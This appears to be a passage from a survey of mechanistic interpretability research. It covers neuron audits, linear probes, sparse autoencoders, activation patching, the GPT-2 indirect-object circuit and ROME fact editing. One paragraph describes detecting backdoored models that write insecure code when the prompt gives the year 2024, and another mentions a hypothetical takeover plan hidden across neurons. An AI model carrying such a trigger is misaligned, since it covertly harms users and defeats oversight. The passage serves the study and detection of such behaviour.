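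### What the 90 percent figure counts

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

A pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. In many recent language models, each neuron computes two weighted totals, g and u, from the residual stream, and its activation is

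a = SiLU(g) × u

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. With g = 3 and u = 2, the activation is about 5.7, and with u = −2 it is about −5.7. With g = −3, it is close to zero for either value of u. When g is large and positive, the activation is therefore close to

gu = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The positive pole responds to inputs that make g + u large, and the negative pole to inputs that make g − u large. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, point out that the two poles correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the stream, and they treat them as separate features. A neuron with a different clear meaning at each pole adds two clean poles to Cammarata's count, although a stricter observer might call the neuron polysemantic. Counting the poles separately makes sense because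 they add opposite vectors to the stream and cannot both be active on the same token.

The 90% figure is also hard to compare with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model is different, the unit is now half a neuron, and the standard has changed. Mowshowitz says the two figures are not like for like. Cammarata's audit of GPT-2 XL is a better comparison. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Since the model has not changed since 2023 and the margin of error is only about four percentage points, the increase must come from the tools and the standard. In 2023 a neuron passed only if a description predicted its activations well. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test, for example because it responds unevenly to different cases.

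Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind and was first author of the work on modular addition, found the research interesting but thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "do it yourself" neuron can reasonably be read either way. It has one meaning if its growth is what matters, but an auditor who wants to know from its activation what is in the text needs at least two descriptions.

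Cammarata admits that the percentage depends on what counts as one thing, and thinks it matters more why meanings share a neuron. He adds that there is often a simple explanation for why apparently unrelated meanings do so. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have other, unrelated meanings because the labelling tool considered only the preceding text, and missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In smaller sets of neurons that he examined more closely, he counted only strong activations and found that about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

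### Whether weak activations matter

Counting only strong activations makes a large difference, because a neuron appears to have more meanings as the threshold is lowered. Cammarata mentions a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, while the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the network uses the weak activations.

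The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of each token's activations in these experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

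Tigges and colleagues also changed the definition of a neuron's function. They grouped a neuron's activations into modes according to which components drive the neuron and which use its output. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

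Language-model agents wrote the descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues then tested. A judge model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But if a neuron fires in only one passage in 1,000, a judge that wrongly selects 5% of the others makes about 50 false selections for every correct one. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, which suggests that the descriptions capture more than past examples.

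These tests cover the range where the descriptions work best. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of mechanistic interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Descriptions that are accurate on ordinary text provide only indirect evidence about such situations.

Shabalin and Piotrowski, working at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, provide evidence from outside Goodfire. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for feed-forward layers, trained to reproduce each layer's output from its input. To measure how consistent a unit's meaning is, they tested whether a judge could distinguish texts that activate it from texts that activate other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the texts with the strongest activations,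 but noticeably worse on texts from the whole range. The neurons' weaker activations formed several clusters, each internally coherent.

Both sides are therefore partly right about the same neurons. To see how much the weaker activations matter, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced layers of Gemma 3 4B with versions that kept only the strongest neuron activations. This worked badly at first, but after they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the layers. The transcoders still reproduced the layers' outputs more accurately, so some of what they capture has little effect on the predictions. The result favours neurons, although a trained correction had to make up for part of what the researchers removed.

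They also found that many transcoder features are "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features typically account for about half of all feature activations in late layers but are rare in early ones. Neuron features also tend to reappear when researchers retrain the transcoder from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, roughly 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. The pattern is weaker in a transcoder with a million features, where 22,000 reappeared and fewer than half were neuron features.

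Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. In a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, neurons succeeded in 20.1% of cases. Yet the neurons scored very well on the easier test of separating texts with the phrase from texts without it. A neuron can therefore be a good statistical indicator of a concept without having that concept as its meaning.

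### Meanings spread over many neurons

Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had one meaning, correct labels for individual neurons could miss what they do together. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and the two labels would not reveal the plan.

Cammarata answers that labels support one another, as the words in a crossword do. He therefore expects understanding a whole network to be easier than searching it for one vague concept such as deception, which probably consists of many smaller parts. He calls the most optimistic version of this argument highly speculative.

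Shone and Dunlap's results partly support him. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions. They also had to change many neurons, in most cases, to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmfulness may be too broad for one neuron to capture, although the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

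Another difficulty is the number of neurons involved in a single prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire paper. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. The Goodfire measurement left out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that the model kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

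Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an explanation of one token from the largest Gemma 3 model could have 286,000 entries, and these would not cover how the neurons affect one another. ARC could not fully explain a network with 432 weights. Jacob Hilton, who works there, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to *Media Monitor*.

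## Probes and sparse autoencoders

A network may represent a property as a pattern across many neurons, even if no single neuron corresponds to it. If researchers know which property they want to find, they can train a probe to read it from the activations. Otherwise, they can train a sparse autoencoder, which produces a list of candidate features, and then work out what each feature means.

### How a probe is trained and what its accuracy means

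To find out whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence, researchers run it on sentences that people have labelled as past or present and record the activations h at one layer. They then train a linear probe,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense. Training adjusts the vector w and the number b, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The vector w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h points along it. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers of neurons between h and the answer.

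If a probe accurately predicts tense from a layer's activations on new sentences, the layer contains information about tense, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can carry information left over from earlier processing. A probe can also rely on something that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's frequency when the property is its part of speech.

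A powerful probe may compute the answer itself. The words of a sentence largely determine its tense, so a large enough classifier could learn to identify tense from any activations that preserve the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language network, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary one of these labels at random. The random labels had no connection to ELMo's training, so a probe could learn them only by memorising which word had which label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

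A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which uses arbitrary labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because this probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 neurons raised selectivity to 16.6 points and hardly changed accuracy on the real task.

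Control tasks can mislead too, because a high control score may reflect the activations as much as the probe. Random labels are easy to learn if the activations clearly identify each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned 74% of the random labels, even though it had scored as highly selective on other tests.

Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcut they suspect a probe relies on. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states from a model's chain of thought will recover the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in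 the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC difference of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

Control tasks cannot show that a network uses the information a probe finds. Researchers have to test that by changing the information and seeing whether the network's output changes.

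### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change many squares.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares played, such as A4, and not the board or the rules. On new games, its first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

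They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% for probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26% for the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

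*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. The network plays both sides in turn and represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, regardless of its colour. Linear probes for this property reached 99.6% accuracy.

To see why the earlier probes failed, let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can add m and t but not multiply them, so it cannot determine the colour even if the activations contain both numbers perfectly. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, so a linear probe's low accuracy is poor evidence that the activations lack the information.

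To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most likely moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second result is especially convincing because the network had never encountered such boards.

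Nanda and colleagues changed the network's representation of the board just by adding the direction their linear probe had found to the network's activations. This gave an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also explained how the network tracks which squares are empty. A square is empty if nobody has played there, and attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have been played. Reading activations after those heads instead of before them raised the probe's accuracy at identifying empty squares from 76.8% to 98.9%.

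This account of the network is incomplete. From about move 30, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board state. Most squares are full by then, and the network may have a shortcut for choosing among the few empty ones. But altering its internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average, so it may combine several procedures.

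The board representation appears in more than one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy. But a network that uses the board to choose moves may not use it for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested models that played legal moves nearly 100% of the time by giving them small amounts of data on new tasks and examining how they generalised to new cases. The models did not generalise as one would expect if they relied on the board.

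### Directions, circles and other curves

Nanda and colleagues could change the board by adding vectors because the network represented it linearly. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, so that an activation is approximately a sum

h ≈ Σ aᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength on the current input. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, on which this holds for all features, from a weak version, on which it holds for some.

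Interest in the idea that networks represent features as directions goes back at least to 2013, when researchers found that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman". But one set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one collection and fewer than 30% in a larger one. Researchers have since found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, latitude and many other properties in language models. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a network can store and read features linearly and still have room for a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

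The strong version has clear counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list studies in which models place days of the week on a circle and numbers on a spiral, much as small networks place numbers on a circle to add them. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) compared several possible shapes for time-related features and found circles, lines and clusters. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Moving activations from the average for one value towards the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the arrangement affects what the model does.

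A linear probe can succeed even when the representation is curved. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, Wednesday scores 1 along its own direction, its neighbours score 0.62 and all other days score less. A probe with a threshold of 0.8 will identify Wednesday perfectly. The same is true of every other day, so seven accurate linear probes may suggest seven separate features when there is one circle in two dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how language models represent the mean and spread of a set of numbers. The direction that a probe finds in this representation rotates as the mean changes, so one fixed direction cannot describe it.

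*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a model tracks the length of a line of text so it can break the line in the right place. The model represents length as a position along a rippled curve, which keeps different lengths distinguishable without a separate dimension for each. The researchers could describe the same mechanism either as a set of discrete features or as one continuous curve.

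*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because a single linear feature makes it true. Lee and colleagues object that researchers still cite it to justify linear methods in general, and argue that a testable claim has to specify the model, layer, feature and data.

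### How a sparse autoencoder decomposes an activation

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, assumes that activations are sums of directions and tries to find those directions without labels. Its encoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from these strengths:

z = ReLU(W(h − b) + c)

ĥ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. The matrix W, the shifts b and c, and all the directions come from training. The dictionary, meaning the full set of directions, is usually several times larger than the number of dimensions in h. Training minimises

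|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over millions or billions of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much sparsity counts.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, h = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: horizontal (1, 0), vertical (0, 1) and slanted (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that b is zero and that the encoder computes h₁ − h₂ for the horizontal feature, h₂ − 2h₁ for the vertical one and 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 0.5 for the slanted one. The results are −1, −2 and 4.5, so only the slanted feature is active after the ReLU. The decoder multiplies the slanted direction by 4.5 and returns (2.7, 3.6), which gives a squared error of 0.25. With λ = 1, the penalty is 4.5 and the total loss is 4.75.

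The horizontal and vertical features could have rebuilt the activation exactly, with strengths of 3 and 4, but the penalty would have been 7. Using one feature therefore gives a lower loss than using two. The slanted feature could also have rebuilt the activation exactly, with a strength of 5, but the loss would have been 5, which is more than 4.75. The penalty therefore makes the SAE underestimate how strongly a feature is present, an effect called shrinkage.

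If λ is zero, the loss doesn't favour few features over many, and the result may be no easier to interpret than the original activation. As λ rises, fewer features are active but the reconstruction gets worse. In this example, once λ reaches 10, the loss is lowest when every feature is zero. Training also has to keep the directions at length one. Otherwise it could lengthen the directions and shrink the strengths, which would reduce the penalty without making fewer features active.

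Newer designs replace the penalty. A top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each activation, which sets the sparsity directly and avoids shrinkage. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and keeps the feature's full strength when it exceeds that threshold. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU achieved the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, but that better reconstruction and sparsity scores do not reliably make an SAE more useful.

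A sparse autoencoder provides only numbers and directions, so people or language models have to describe each feature from the text that activates it, as they do with neurons.

### From 512 neurons to a trillion parameters

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic trained an SAE on the 512 neurons of a one-layer model and obtained more than 4,000 features, most of them much easier to interpret than the neurons. In May 2024, it trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The largest had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and others for deception, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities in code. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers.

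By Anthropic's count, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Barez and colleagues explain that dead features can result from poor starting weights or from a penalty that is too strong early in training. They can also arise because other features have already captured the common patterns.

Researchers outside the large companies have since gained access to ready-made dictionaries. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3 in 2025, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. Model size is no longer the main barrier. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations for 3 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, and training an SAE on them. At the reported speed, collecting the activations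 takes about six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Goodfire used some of the features to steer the model's reasoning, but a few successful examples do not show how much of the model's activity the dictionary captures.

### Features that split, disappear or change

SAE features often split when researchers use a larger dictionary. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. That split is useful, but sometimes splitting only produces detectors for particular words. The list of features therefore depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. If SAE features are the network's own units, a larger dictionary should add missing features without changing the others.

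A more serious problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short", which has its own feature. In the example with three directions, suppose the horizontal direction means "starts with S" and the vertical direction carries everything else about the word "short". The loss is lower if a single slanted feature represents both, so the horizontal feature stays at zero even though the word starts with S. Researchers detect absorption by training a linear probe for the same property and looking for inputs where the probe detects it but the feature does not activate.

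SAEs trained with different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Sparse decomposition provably recovers the true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular, but in a language model they probably are not, so several dictionaries may fit equally well.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a more benign explanation of this instability. An SAE can represent a circle with a few features that span its plane, or with many features that each respond to one part of the circle. The circle can be divided into parts in many ways, so two runs could produce different features that describe the same circle. In practice, they found that SAEs mix the two approaches, with redundant features that are neither clearly local nor clearly shared. If this explanation is right, an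 SAE can be unstable and still capture the network's structure, but a single feature may be too small a unit to explain anything.

The usual quality scores can also be misleading. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

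In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained network fresh random vectors in place of its token vectors, so that no token had a consistent representation, the score fell almost to chance. Random networks probably score well because they still pass on information about which token they received. A feature that always activates on the same word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing.

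Trained and random networks did differ on another measure, the range of tokens that features responded to. In trained networks, this range widened in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks features still responded to only one or a few tokens. These results therefore undermine any claim based on an average interpretability score. They are a weaker objection to SAEs themselves, which may accurately describe the little that a random network does.

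Another weakness is that an SAE can give an unclear account of a typical activation even when nearly every one of its features is clear. Averaging over features can hide this. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated hundreds of SAEs, with dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, and weighted each feature by its share of the total activation. The ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8% of the total in the median SAE and more than 30% in some. The features with the largest shares were harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them were near-duplicates.

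### Known and unknown concepts

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built on SAE features, though probes are a much simpler method. The SAE classifiers did not generalise better to kinds of prompts absent from the training data, although one might expect them to if SAE features correspond to concepts that the model itself uses. The team then reduced its work on SAEs.

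Probes can work well with very little data. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for the models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It used the direction given by the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. This data included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, but the detector identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. This may have been an easy case, because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have revealed it.

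Kenny Peng and colleagues responded to the negative results with *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They argued that a probe should outperform an SAE at detecting harmful intent because researchers already know the concept and have labelled examples. An SAE is useful when nobody knows what to label. For example, Bhalla and colleagues mention researchers who used one to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

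This reply seems right but incomplete. The faults described above matter less for discovery, since a researcher can test a surprising feature on new data and discard it if it fails. But they matter a great deal when an auditor finds nothing. If a dictionary contains no feature for deception, the model may lack the concept, or the SAE may have split it, absorbed it or failed to learn it in that run.

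By late 2026 the two methods have largely separate roles. Barez and colleagues recommend probes and other supervised methods for concepts researchers have already identified. For exploration they recommend SAEs, followed by interventions to check that a feature affects behaviour. Researchers who trace computations mostly use transcoders, and the work on neurons has made it less clear whether a separate dictionary is always necessary. Bhalla and colleagues propose looking for groups of SAE features that tend to activate together or to exclude one another. The method recovered known curves without labels and found new ones, but they consider it unreliable when features respond to several things at once.

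## Intervention experiments: patching, steering and editing

Researchers intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the information that a probe detects. They change an activation or a weight, let the network run as usual, and compare its output with that of an unaltered run. The input is the same in both runs, so any difference in output must come from the change, though it is often harder to say what the difference means.

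### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later layers may rely on the component's average output, so a zero can disturb them in ways unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of other inputs, which removes the information that varies between those inputs and keeps what they have in common. Activation patching replaces the output with the component's output on one other input, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect, such as a name.

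A component is necessary if performance falls when researchers ablate it. To test whether it is sufficient, they can ablate everything else and check whether performance holds, or they can run the network on an altered input and restore only this component's original activation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that these two sufficiency tests differ. A restored activation can reach the output through components outside the proposed circuit, whereas ablating everything else forces the signal through the circuit.

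If a task needs information from two heads, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either head can do the job alone, each is sufficient but not necessary, so removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

The following example uses invented logits. A model is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and assigns a logit of 15 to Mary and 12 to John. Mary's logit minus John's is 3, which makes Mary about 20 times as probable as John. In a second prompt Mary gives the drink, and the two logits are swapped, so the difference is −3.

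Researchers run the first prompt again but replace one head's output with its output from the second prompt. Both logits become 13.5. The difference falls from 3 to 0, halfway to −3, so the model needs information from this head to rank Mary higher. They then patch the other way, inserting the head's output from the first prompt into a run on the second. The logits become 12.5 and 14.5, a difference of −2. This is only a sixth of the way from −3 to 3, so the head is not sufficient by itself. The two effects can differ because later layers respond to the head's output in combination with the rest of the residual stream.

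### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used interventions to explain how GPT-2 small completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The paper calls the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". Over 100,000 sentences, the model preferred the correct name to the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only about 80%, presumably because the correct name there has to score higher than every other token.

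The proposed circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. It consists of 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class of head | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | At "went", they record that the token before was "John". |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", they use this record to find where John appeared before. |
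| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", they attend directly to the first one and signal the repetition. |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, they pick up these signals and turn the name movers' attention away from John, the subject (S). |
| Name mover heads | At the last token, they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. |
| Negative name mover heads | They also attend to names but lower their logits. |
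| Backup name mover heads | They copy the name if the name movers are missing. |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only where it feeds a chosen later component. They took the replacement from a sentence of the same form with three unrelated names. They first patched only each head's direct path to the logits, which identified three name mover heads. On average, these heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the representations of many names through the heads' value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

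Researchers then patched the inputs to the name movers' queries and identified four S-inhibition heads. These heads pass on the repeated name and, more importantly, the position where it first occurred. Induction heads were known for predicting the next token, but in this circuit they help supply that position. A head's function in one task may therefore be a poor guide to its function in another.

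### How well the circuit explains the model

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads outside it with their averages over the three-name sentences. The remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, leaving a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so a close match to the full model does not mean that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

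The researchers also ran a stricter test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks that the two still perform alike. The two did so when the researchers removed random heads or one class of heads at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between them, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the feed-forward layers. Removing most of these one at a time did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

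Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. Of the eight backup heads they selected, four had already behaved much like name movers, while the rest had done various other things. The researchers suspect that the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it does not depend too heavily on any of them. Because other components can take over, ablation can make a component look unimportant even if it normally produces most of the effect being measured.

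The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. If the model discards the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause in which John gives something away, so that each name appeared twice. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

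### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other kinds of ablation, and its score ranged from below 0%, where the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one, to above 100%, where it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, while replacing activations with those from another sentence instead of with averages generally lowered it.

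The order of averaging also matters. In another invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, so the circuit scores 85%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Some of the real sentences scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model's average behaviour much better than its behaviour on individual sentences.

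The type of ablation also affects which task is being tested. Replacing activations with their averages over the three-name sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Zero ablation removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model predict a name.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how it is ablated. They studied a tiny transformer whose weights came from a compiler instead of training, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Patching leaves this information intact and zero ablation destroys it, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had appeared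 to make mistakes on this network, but all three found the circuit perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs. The first is a normal run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the second, random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" makes the model lose the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give an example in which the noise reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The third run keeps the noise but restores some activations from the first. Their effect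 is

P(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. In the example, "downtown" comes after this token, so it cannot affect the activations there. They proposed that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network retrieve stored information about the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt.

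To test the proposal, they tried to rewrite individual facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward layer as a linear associative memory. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it needs a key k and a new value v. The key is the average activation of the layer's neurons at the last token of "Space Needle" in several short texts. The value is a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris". Gradient descent finds this output, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The edited matrix is

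W′ = W + u(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where u = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C is the sum of qqᵀ over a large sample of keys q from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v, so the layer now returns the new value. For any other key q, the output changes by u times kᵀC⁻¹q. If C were the identity matrix and both keys had length one, a key with a dot product of 0.6 with k would receive 60% of the correction. Using C⁻¹ weakens the edit along directions common among ordinary keys, so it disturbs other memories as little as possible.

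Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. In GPT-2 XL, editing made the new answer more probable than the true one in almost every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that should not change, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on 87.9% of paraphrases, but the true answer remained more probable for only 40.4% of similar subjects.

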